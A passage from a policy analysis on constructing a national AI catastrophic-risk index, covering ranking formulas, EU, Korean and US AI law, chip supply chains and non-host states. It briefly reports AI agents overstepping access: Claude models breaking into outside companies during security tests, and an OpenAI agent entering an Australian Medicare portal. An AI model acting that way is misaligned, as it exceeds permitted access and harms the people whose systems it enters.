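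For a catastrophic-risk index, the chart should come first. If the makers also want a ranking, gap times share is the better choice because it is easy to explain and its parts add up to the weighted average. This formula will make D look minor, so the ranking needs a warning beside any country that has both the capacity to train or run a dangerous model and a very low oversight score. The cube-root formula is a useful check, but its near-tie between A and D is too sensitive to small errors to present as the main result.

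### Testing whether the ranking holds

The Joint Research Centre's audits follow the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which it published with the OECD in 2008. The test takes four steps:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the data behind the shares, the scoring of the indicators and the formula, with the alternatives for each.
2. Recalculate the ranking for every combination, or for a large random sample if there are too many.
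3. For each country, drop the lowest and highest tenth of its ranks and publish the range that remains.
4. Change one choice at a time to find out which affects the ranking most.

Becker and Saisana recalculated the 2018 index in 32 ways, using eight measures of scale, two ways of putting the indicators on a common scale, and either their mean or median. They called the ranking reasonably robust, but some of the ranges are hard to reconcile with that. Bermuda, officially 36th, ranged from 4th to 104th. The UK's official rank of 23rd was outside its range of 55th to 106th.

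One reason may be that 28 of the 32 versions used a different measure of scale from the official one. Some of these, such as trade in goods, have little to do with financial secrecy. Becker and Saisana acknowledged that the ranges would narrow if the network could rule out such measures on principle. An AI index should likewise test only defensible shares, and the number of data centres is too weak a measure to include.

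Becker and Saisana left the combining formula out of the 32 versions because they considered it mainly a conceptual choice. An index-maker should test different formulas as well, but report the ranges for each one separately. Pooling the ranges would mix uncertainty about the facts with disagreement about what the index is for.

The test is small enough to run in full on the five countries. The hosted share can weight compute, training and custody equally, or give any one of them half the weight, which makes four sets of shares. The oversight scores of A, B, C and D can each stay the same or move up or down by five points, which makes 81 combinations; E's score makes no difference because its share is zero. Together, these give 324 versions for each formula.

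| Country | Rank range, gap × share | Rank range, gap³ × ∛share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 1–2 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

With simple multiplication, the order hardly changes, and C overtakes D in only 18 of the 324 versions. With the cube and cube root, D ranks first in 153 versions and A in the other 171, so the index can't be used to determine which is worse. Even with the original oversight scores, D ranks first if compute counts for half of the hosted share.

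To test whether a ranking reflects only size, its makers can give every country the same oversight score and recalculate. If the order stays the same, the ranking only lists countries by size. Rank correlations give a finer measure if they exclude non-host states, whose zeros would exaggerate the agreement. Among the four host states, the ranking from simple multiplication has a correlation of 0.67 with hosted share and 0.33 with the oversight gap. The ranking from the cube-root formula has a correlation of 0.33 with share and 0.67 with the gap. A correlation close to 1 with share and close to 0 with the gap would mean that the oversight scores had barely affected the ranking.

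B is the clearest case of a country whose rank changes with the formula but not with the data. It comes second in all 324 versions that use one formula and third in all 324 that use the other. Better data on chips or laws would not settle B's rank unless they changed its numbers by more than the test allows. Its rank depends on whether the ranking's makers think small host states with lax oversight add risk in proportion to their activity or far beyond it, and the makers should state that view next to the ranking.

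## Scoring laws that bind foreign developers

Multiplying by hosted share gives country E a score of zero, although it has the best rules of the five countries. If A's developers want to sell their models in E, E's rules may change how they test and protect those models. An index that ignores this effect gives E no credit for reducing a risk that originates in A.

The EU is the main real example of a jurisdiction whose law binds foreign developers. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and of these only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Most of the developers it targets are American or Chinese.

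### How a law reaches a developer abroad

A government can set conditions for doing business on its own territory, even though it can't send inspectors into another country's laboratories without consent. These conditions usually apply when a company places a product on the market. Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties whether its headquarters are in Paris or San Francisco.

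A law that applies to foreign developers because they sell in a country is only as strong as that country's market is valuable to them, since they can escape the law by not selling there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "inelasticity" for producers' limited ability to take their business elsewhere, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act. The EU has 450 million consumers, as Christoph (2026) notes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, so leaving it would be expensive. A developer might well stop selling in a country of five million people to avoid an inspection.

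A company can sell a model over the internet without an office in the buyer's country. The EU and South Korea therefore require certain foreign developers to appoint a local representative. This gives the regulator a local contact who must answer its orders, though it doesn't in itself make any model safer.

Conditions on chips and cloud services apply earlier, before a developer has a model to sell. American export controls already limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, although their purpose is to deny capacity rather than improve safety. Belfield, writing in 2024, started from American reporting rules of the time, which covered large foreign computing jobs in data centres owned by US companies. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI behind much of that policy. Belfield proposed going much further than the reporting rules, so that a country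 could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Trager, Harack and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits how governments oversee their airlines. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A's government would then have to improve its own rules to keep its exporters in business.

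The two sanctions would affect different countries. A chip embargo threatens countries that buy their chips abroad much more than the United States, whose companies design most of them. An import ban could hurt the United States only if its main trading partners were willing to bear the cost of enforcing it. No such scheme exists, so an index should give it no credit yet. If one did lead A to adopt better rules, the improvement would appear in A's oversight score, and crediting the importing countries too would count it twice.

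### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for these models, as interface, a European think tank, explains. All providers must document their models, except those that release them under a free and open-source licence. The exception doesn't apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

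A Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Christoph writes that under the Code, developers of systemic-risk models write a safety and security framework, evaluate each model before release, send a report on it to the AI Office (the European Commission's regulator for these models), and report incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. The company is still bound by the Act, because providers can show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

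The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the enforcement framework took effect, as the law firm Slaughter and May confirms in its guide *The EU AI Act*.

The AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual global revenue, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also order a model's recall.

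No fine or recall of a general-purpose model appears to be on the public record so far. That is weak evidence about enforcement, since early requests for documents could well be confidential and an investigation takes longer than a few months. But an index should still score a record of fining above the power to fine. In its assessment, the World Internet Conference likewise does not count adopting a rule as implementing it. Its records stop on 31 August 2026, so the AI Office had only four weeks to take any action that would count.

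### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean law has been in force since 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and requires foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds to appoint a local representative.

The Act requires operators of the most compute-intensive systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor safety incidents. These duties apply to systems that reach 10^26 operations and meet the capability and severity tests described earlier. They are less demanding than the EU's. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample included South Korea, found no binding duty there for developers to evaluate their models, so a company can apparently comply with the law through a risk assessment that involves little testing.

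Penalties are the Korean law's weakest part. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The EU's maximum fine for the developer with $20 billion in revenue is about 30,000 times as high. The Korean fine gives a large company little reason to comply, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or its relations with the Korean government.

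### Models that never leave the developer

A law that applies to foreign developers only when they sell models in the country does not cover some of the most capable models, because they are not for sale. Developers use new models internally for months before release, and they never release some of them. One of the three Claude models that broke into outside companies during Anthropic's security tests was an internal research model.

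The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a developer's next product is arguably essential to that product, and so may fall outside the exclusion, but no court has ruled on this.

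If a developer plans to release a model in Europe, the EU's Code requires evaluations before the model goes on sale. The EU's rules do much less about a model that the developer never intends to offer there. The Korean Act probably doesn't cover a model used only internally in another country, because that use has no direct effect on Korean users or the Korean market.

California's frontier AI law applies instead to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

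| Law | What triggers it | Maximum fine | Models used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | 3% of global turnover | Mostly not covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Probably not covered |
| California's frontier AI law | Training a model above 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | Covered by risk summaries |

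A large market can't fully replace the advantage that host states have in regulating internal models. A foreign government would have to reach those models through chips or cloud services, which developers need whether or not they sell anything.

### Does EU law change conduct worldwide?

The term "Brussels effect" refers to EU product standards becoming the norm worldwide. The best-known digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an equivalent for AI. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's planned AI rules would spread in the same way. They expected some parts to have a global impact and others most likely to stay in Europe.

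A European standard spreads when a company can't separate its European product from the rest, or when doing so would cost more than applying the standard everywhere. Bradford calls this condition "non-divisibility".

In an April 2026 essay summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argued that companies can vary AI compliance by country more easily than they could vary privacy compliance. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documentation, giving European customers and regulators full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Keeping two sets adds little cost because most of the expense is in building the model, which the developer does only once.

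Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about the Code of Practice. He argued that its safety measures apply to the model itself, not to the systems built on it, and that because customising a model for each market would be costly, the Code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it.

The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph made an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, provided that the EU specifies them early enough. What remains in dispute is how many of the current duties already do so, and the answer varies from one duty to another:

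- Protecting model weights is hard to confine to one market. A thief who steals an American copy has the same model as one who steals a European copy, so guarding only the European copy achieves little.
- A dangerous-capability evaluation gives the developer the same knowledge everywhere, even if only the AI Office receives the report. Whether the developer acts on the results outside Europe is another matter.
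- Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights. A company could keep a second version without that training, but would have to test and maintain both.
- A filter that checks users' requests is separate from the model, so the developer can switch it off outside Europe.
- Incident reports and model reports go to a particular regulator and can easily differ by country.

On this reading, Iradukunda is largely right about security and model training, while Christoph is right about filters and reporting. An index-maker should therefore score each duty separately before deciding how far the law reaches.

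Paperwork can also spread to other countries without changing the model. In his February article, Christoph describes a compliance team choosing between a documentation package for Europe alone and one that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra can also use. If the EU standardises its reporting format, the shared package becomes cheaper. He thinks this applies mainly to countries that import AI, since those with industrial ambitions may prefer their own framework even if it costs more. Sharing documentation would help importing countries judge a model, but it would reduce the risk originating in A only if their judgements led A's developers to change something.

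The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce its rules at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the AI Act's implementation has been repeatedly delayed and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. Earlier technology rules took hold abroad partly because few politicians paid attention, but the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic interest. He concludes that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how companies and public bodies use AI.

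The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and so did the Commission's enforcement powers. That counts somewhat against Leicht's pessimism, but his main prediction is about what happens when the Commission tries to fine a large American company, and it has not yet been tested.

There is little direct evidence that the EU's rules have changed developers' conduct. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably move frontier companies toward safer practices, but it appeared two days after the Code. A better test would compare a developer's safeguards inside and outside Europe, before and after August 2025. If the safeguards improved everywhere soon after a duty took effect, and the developer's home country had introduced no similar duty, it would be reasonable to credit the EU.

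### A formula for legal reach

An index can score a foreign law by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

legal reach = strength × coverage × enforceability

Strength is the proportion of risk the law would remove if developers fully complied. Coverage is the share of another country's frontier activity that the law applies to. Enforceability is how far developers comply, or can be expected to. Multiplying the three makes sense because a strict law that covers nobody, or that everyone ignores, should score zero.

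Suppose E's law reaches developers in A. Its strength is 0.9, from E's oversight score of 90. Coverage is 0.6, because 60% of A's frontier activity goes into models that its developers sell in E, while the rest goes into models they use internally or sell only elsewhere. Enforceability is 0.5. The law's reach is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, so it removes 27% of whatever risk it is applied to.

A's own rules leave an oversight gap of 60. If E's law reduces that remaining gap by 27%, A's gap falls to 60 × (1 − 0.27) = 43.8. Since A hosts 70% of the world's frontier activity, this 16.2-point drop lowers the weighted world gap by 0.7 × 16.2 = 11.3 points, from 56.5 to 45.2.

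The index should credit those 11.3 points to E and leave A's score at 40, because A's government did nothing to earn them. The points belong in a separate column. E's hosted share times its gap is zero, so subtracting the points from that product would give E a negative risk, which would confuse readers.

People who disagree about the Brussels effect would now choose different inputs. The next table uses invented figures. Its row for divisible compliance assumes that only a tenth of A's activity is affected, and its row for fragile enforcement assumes that developers mostly ignore the law.

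| Assumption | Strength | Coverage | Enforceability | A's gap | World gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures act on the model (Iradukunda) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Developers comply separately in each market (Christoph) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Enforcement is politically fragile (Leicht) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 |

E's credit is 11.3 points in the first row but only about 2 in the others. Even modest errors compound because the formula multiplies three judgements. If each input could be 0.1 higher or lower, the law's reach could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.42, and the world gap from 49.8 to 38.9. The credit should therefore appear as a range.

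Coverage is the easiest of the three to base on data, since developers announce where they sell their models. Enforceability needs a published scale, or researchers will score it by how much they like the law. The scale could assign 0.1 to duties without working penalties, 0.3 to fines too small to worry a large company, 0.5 to serious powers with no record of use, and 0.8 to serious powers that a regulator has used against a foreign developer. The EU would currently get 0.5, and South Korea would get 0.1 until its grace period ends. Two of the World Internet Conference's factual questions already cover relevant evidence, namely rulings against foreign providers and compliance reviews for cross-border services.

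The example also assumes that E's law affects only A's developers. If it covered all four host states equally well, the world gap would fall to 41.2. Estimating coverage for each host state would be better, because developers in B may not sell anything in E.

### When two regimes cover the same developer

The calculation above assumes that E's law catches 27% of what gets past A's. This assumption suits rules that catch different problems. If A requires developers to report incidents and E requires outside experts to test models before release, each law can prevent harm that the other would miss. Two independent regulators checking compliance with the same duty can also catch more violations than one, if each sometimes misses one.

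If both laws require the same thing, E's adds nothing, because a developer that has already written a safety framework for A can send a copy to E without making any model safer. In that case, only the stronger regime should count. E's law provides 27 points of oversight in A and A's own rules provide 40, so the gap stays at 60 and E gets no credit.

Real laws usually overlap only in part, so comparing them duty by duty is better than comparing whole regimes. Suppose A scores 70 for incident reporting and 10 for model evaluation, an average of 40. After adjusting for coverage and enforceability, E's law provides 14 and 40 respectively, an average of 27.

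| Duty | A's own rules | E's law in A | Stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 70 | 14 | 70 |
| Model evaluation | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| **Average** | **40** | **27** | **55** |

A's gap falls from 60 to 45 and the world gap from 56.5 to 46.0. E now earns 10.5 points, all for evaluation, where A's rules are weak. This should be the default method, and the index-maker should use the successive-filter calculation only for duties where there is evidence that the second regulator catches what the first misses.

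### Counting EU law once

The AI Act applies in 27 member states, and an index can easily count it too often. When Schwab and colleagues scored countries to select their sample, they rated general AI laws from 0 (none) to 10 (full enforcement), with 6 for an adopted law and 8 for one in partial enforcement. They gave each EU country the higher of its national and EU scores, so Italy's own AI law of 2025 would add nothing as long as the EU's law scored at least as high. The World Internet Conference credits EU regulations to each member state in its sample. It allows the same fact to support several indicators but counts it only once within each.

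These rules prevent one country from getting double credit for one law, but several countries could still each get full credit for the same effect abroad. If E were a bloc of 27 members and the index gave each member the 11.3 points, the total would be about 306, more than five times the entire world gap.

The solution is to treat the law's effects at home and abroad differently. EU law should count in full in the oversight scores of both France and Germany, because it governs separate activity in each. Its effect on American developers happens only once, so the credit should go to the EU as a single entry. That also reflects who enforces the rules on general-purpose models, since the AI Office does so for the whole bloc. If the format has no room for a bloc, the makers can divide the credit equally, which gives each member about 0.4 points. (The UK and its territories posed a different problem,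 because London's influence extended over several sets of laws.)

### US state laws and federal pre-emption

The United States has the opposite structure, with one national score covering several state laws. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws passed by Congress between 2016 and 2025. It counts state laws separately, and states passed 150 in 2025 alone. Over the decade, California passed 62, New York 18 and Illinois 15. Most of these laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so their number is a poor measure of oversight.

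The World Internet Conference counts state laws toward a country's result if its researchers note where the laws apply. On its indicator for laws and ethical rules, a single state law is enough for tier B, and a regulator's action on a specific AI product can raise the country to tier A. The top tier requires general AI legislation and binding duties for general-purpose models. Both presumably have to be national, since the Conference lists state rules separately. This prevents state laws from being counted as a complete national regime. But the method gives a law from a state without any AI industry as much credit as one from California, and noting where a law applies doesn't change the tier.

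An index of frontier risk should instead measure how much of the country's frontier activity a state law covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all in California, so California's law alone covers much of the American total. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to many of the same companies. If laws in California, New York and Illinois each removed 30% of the risk from the same developers, treating them as successive filters would give 66 points of oversight, while counting only the strongest would give 30. The lower figure is much more accurate if the laws require nearly the same documents.

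Laws should be compared duty by duty here too. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, whereas New York will give them 72 hours. Once New York's rule is in force, it should therefore replace California's in the American score for incident reporting. California's law should still count for internal models if its duty is stronger there. An Illinois law that repeated either duty would not add to the score.

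Congress could override these state laws, which is called federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to limit or pre-empt state AI laws, according to Stanford HAI. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law in court or withhold money, but it can't repeal the law. Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption law since, so the state laws should count for now.

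The score is nonetheless fragile. Suppose 15 of A's 40 points come from state laws and Congress abolishes them without replacing them. A's oversight score falls to 25 and the weighted world gap rises from 56.5 to 67.0. That 10.5-point rise would cancel most of the 11.3-point reduction that E's law achieves in the main example. If the federal government replaced the state laws with duties of equal strength, the gap would not change, so the index should score the replacement and not penalise pre-emption itself.

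Pre-emption would also raise the value of foreign law. With A at 25, E's 27 points of oversight would exceed A's, so E would start to earn credit even under the stronger-regime rule, though only 1.4 points. If E's law is treated as a successive filter, it would be worth 14.2 points instead of 11.3.

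## Scoring states with no frontier developer

Country E's hosted share is zero, so its score in the ranking would stay at zero even if its oversight score fell from 90 to 10. The ranking therefore gives E's government no reason to improve anything, and readers can't tell from it whether E checks chip exports carefully or lets smugglers use its ports. The credit for legal reach helps only a country whose market matters to foreign developers.

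The usual formula still works for some countries with no frontier developer. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is a host state because it has large data centres and copies of OpenAI's models.

### Four ways to avoid the zero

The remedy that takes the least work is to leave non-host states out. The share-weighted average stays at 43.5 because E had no weight in it, and the makers do not have to research perhaps 150 countries. But they also stop tracking any non-host state that makes essential chip components or lets smuggled chips through. If a non-host state later becomes a host state, they will have no earlier scores for comparison.

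A minimum weight keeps every country in the index. If E counts as having 1% of the world's frontier activity, the weighted average rises only from 43.5 to 44.0. But in a real index, 150 non-host states with 1% each would hold 60% of the total weight, and even a minimum of 0.1% would give them 13%. The Financial Secrecy Index's formula makes this worse because its cube root enlarges small shares. With a 1% minimum, a non-host state with D's gap of 80 would have a value of about 110,000, more than half of A's 191,800. Any minimum weight also makes the recorded hosted share false for non-host states.

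Ranking states with no frontier developer separately compares each country with others in the same position. But if the questions stay the same, many of them will cover rules that apply to nobody. A country with a strict law on frontier training but no developers subject to it would rank above one that inspects every shipment of chips.

The best solution is to ask states with no frontier developer different questions, about things they can affect, and to list them separately, because their scores won't be comparable with those of states that host a developer.

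### Two lists in the nuclear security index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, uses this approach in its index of nuclear security. The 2026 edition ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how well they secure it against theft. It separately ranks 154 countries and areas with less or none on how well they support global efforts. NTI includes the second group because thieves could use these places as safe havens, staging grounds or transit routes.

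Both lists cover international commitments, how well a country carries them out, and background risks such as corruption and armed conflict. Only the list for countries with material also covers how much they hold and how they guard it. In the 2023 edition, researchers scored those countries on 74 detailed points and the others on 29, according to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023). A panel of experts helped set different weights for each list.

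Scoring countries on separate lists can reveal opposite trends. In 2023, the median score of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the history of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) index. Over the same period, the median for Global South countries without such material rose by 3.5 points, according to NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security*. A single median for all 176 countries and areas could have hidden the decline, because most of them have no such material.

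Countries can also move between lists. The list of countries with material shrank from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2018, as ten countries removed all or most of theirs. In AI, the equivalent list will probably grow as more countries build data centres, so an index-maker should fix the boundary in advance. A sensible one is the capacity to train or run a dangerous model. Any boundary will misplace some countries, though. For example, NTI relies on public information, so a country with a few grams at each of many sites counts as having no material, even if the total exceeds a kilogram.

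NTI's list for countries without nuclear material gives credit for joining international efforts. Since 2023, 13 such countries, including Ghana, Mongolia and Uruguay, have joined a committee that works on nuclear security guidance, according to NTI's *What the data shows*. Membership deserves some credit, but it doesn't show that a country would catch a smuggler. An AI index also needs questions specific to countries without a frontier developer, because some of these countries control things that every developer needs.

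### Chip-making equipment and manufacture

Four economies without a frontier developer dominate parts of the chip supply chain. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals, silicon wafers and other machines used in chipmaking.

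Shortages at these points can limit the whole industry. Europe 2031 expects AI compute growth to slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV lithography. Memory can be just as important. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could be about 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. The effect also varies between host states. Epoch AI considers China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

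A government may have this power but be unable to use it without severely damaging its own economy. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries with a large role in the supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he suggests that such countries tie specific industries to American AI development in ways that benefit both sides. Doing so might make these countries harder to ignore, but it would not in itself make any model safer.

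An index should therefore report two numbers separately. The first is the share of the world's AI chips that would be hard to make without the country's products. The second rates, from 0 to 100, how well its government controls exports of those products. The rating could cover whether the government licenses exports, checks who the final buyer is, refuses or revokes licences, and can require buyers to meet safety conditions. If the rating left out safety conditions, a country could score well just for denying chips to a rival.

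### Countries that chips pass through

An index could detect a transit problem by comparing two countries' customs records. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 84% by value of the servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 are missing from Malaysia's export records. Anyone with access to customs data can calculate the equivalent percentage for other pairs of countries.

Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but the pattern does not prove it. Customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by next destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore could therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Singapore. A large gap between trading partners' records is a good reason to investigate a country, but not to deduct points automatically.

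Company records can help the investigation. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked at Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of this hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its complicated ownership may lead back to China. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate how many chips traders divert, because it used six months of government records and counted only chips that documents mention explicitly.

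A score based on known cases would have the same problem, because a country with detailed public records would look worse than one that publishes nothing. It is safer to score whether the government requires permits for re-export, checks who owns large importers, confirms that servers are still where the buyer said they would be, and prosecutes offenders. The gap in the customs data can appear beside this score, along with the value of the trade, because an 84% gap matters much more in a trade worth billions than in one worth a few million.

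### What these countries have enacted

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the rules of countries without a frontier developer. They searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, one of which was the EU, for provisions on general-purpose AI published by 30 July 2026. The search covered four areas:

- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
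- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and monitoring for breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction. Of these provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

The number of provisions is a poor guide to how much a country requires of developers. The United Kingdom has 44, of which 12 are binding, but those 12 are in laws on online safety and crime and impose no duty on providers of general-purpose models. South Korea has 16, but its law sets a compute threshold and requires developers to assess risks. An index that counted provisions would wrongly rank the United Kingdom above South Korea.

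Scores based on binding law can also understate a government's influence. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert there told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers recorded what each document requires, not what happens in practice. Their framework also draws partly on the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this is one reason the EU covers it so completely. They chose the sample deliberately, so the 22% isn't an estimate for all countries without a frontier developer.

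### Model evaluation and incident response

Governments can test foreign companies' models if the companies give them access. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which only six are binding. They conclude that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but this doesn't quite fit their detailed results, which list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. An index-maker should read that article before giving South Korea a zero for evaluation.

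Scores should reflect a state's ability to evaluate models as well as its formal duties. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it has no statutory powers and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a similar body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The evaluation score should separately rate technical skill, access to models before release, and the power to require changes. The United Kingdom would score well on skill, less well on access, and zero on power. Access needs its own score because outside evaluators report that developers give it inconsistently and sometimes allow days rather than weeks for testing.

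For incident response, Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to those who fail to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 have no stated consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

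Giving 25 points for each part would penalise a defensible choice. India's AI guidelines deliberately attach no penalties to reports made to a proposed national database, in the hope that companies will disclose more. The success of this approach depends on how many useful reports arrive, so half the score should depend on evidence that authorities receive reports, warn others and follow up. Schwab and colleagues also found no body in the sample responsible for combining reports across developers. A state with no frontier developer could still set one up.

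### Should these countries focus on deployment instead?

Leicht's doubts about enforcing EU rules are part of his broader case against trying to influence from abroad how American and Chinese companies build models. He argues that campaigning for such influence uses up scarce talent and makes safety advocates look willing to sacrifice their own country's interests.

He would put the effort into deployment and resilience. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare for AI misuse, and those governments can invest in defences even if they can't regulate the models. They will also have trouble taxing foreign AI companies if income moves from local workers to those companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

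In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. If they did, they would move to the list of host states.

Schwab and colleagues answer that these countries have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends". Most of the countries' rules concern how people use AI, for instance in public services, banks and online platforms. Of the 127 prohibitions in the data, 90 ban or restrict a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. The researchers regard this as a different design, not a failed attempt to regulate models, and argue that governments can close many of the remaining gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

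This answer is more a correction of Leicht's picture than a refutation of his advice. It shows that governments already regulate deployment, but not that the rules work. Nor have those rules concentrated on catastrophic risk. Among the prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues found only one on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking capabilities. (They left out military and national-security law, which may contain more.)

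An index of catastrophic risk should therefore give credit only for deployment rules that address catastrophic harm, and show this credit as a separate resilience score. Better defences in E reduce the damage an AI system can do there, but they don't change how A's developers train or test their models.

### Being harmed and being able to prevent harm

In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The affected system was in Australia, but the agent's developer was American.

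Australia had few ways to influence that company's choices. Australia has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI, the most of any jurisdiction outside the EU in Schwab and colleagues' data, but the binding ones apply only to particular sectors and none requires a developer to test its model. In June 2026 it also had no major AI computing cluster known to be operating, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it probably couldn't have stopped the agent by cutting off its chips.

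Australia's government could still make public systems harder to enter, look for unusual activity, warn other countries and ask OpenAI for an explanation. Australia should get credit for these measures under resilience and incident response. The incident itself should not lower its score, although it might in the AGILE Index, which subtracts points for recorded incidents. Otherwise, a country could lose points because a foreign company's agent had entered its systems, and lose more for reporting the incident honestly.

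Suppose an agent from country A enters a health portal in E, and E responds by raising its resilience score from 40 to 80. E's residents are safer, but the agent can still enter a portal in B or C, so the weighted world gap stays at 56.5. A had more power than E to prevent the harm. If A instead introduces testing rules that raise its oversight score by 10 points, the world gap falls by 7 and every country benefits.

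### Rules for data centres not yet built

A non-host state has the most influence over a data centre before construction starts, when the company still needs permits, land and a grid connection. Speed is especially valuable to the company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled.

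They recommend faster approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy. A government could add safety conditions, such as secure storage of model weights, access for inspectors and reports on large training runs. If faster approval saved a company six months, worth about $350 million in their model, the company could meet quite expensive conditions and still gain. The offer works only if the government can speed up approval.

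An index should score these rules before the data center opens, and there is time to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied.

### Adding planned capacity to the hosted share

A forward-looking share estimates how much of the world's compute a country will host at a future date. Each planned site counts in proportion to its chance of being ready by then:

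expected capacity = working capacity + sum of (planned capacity × chance of completion)

The share is the result divided by the expected world total. Suppose E has no working capacity but has 10 gigawatts planned, and the world will have 100 gigawatts in three years.

| Stage of E's projects | Planned capacity | Chance of completion in three years | Expected capacity |
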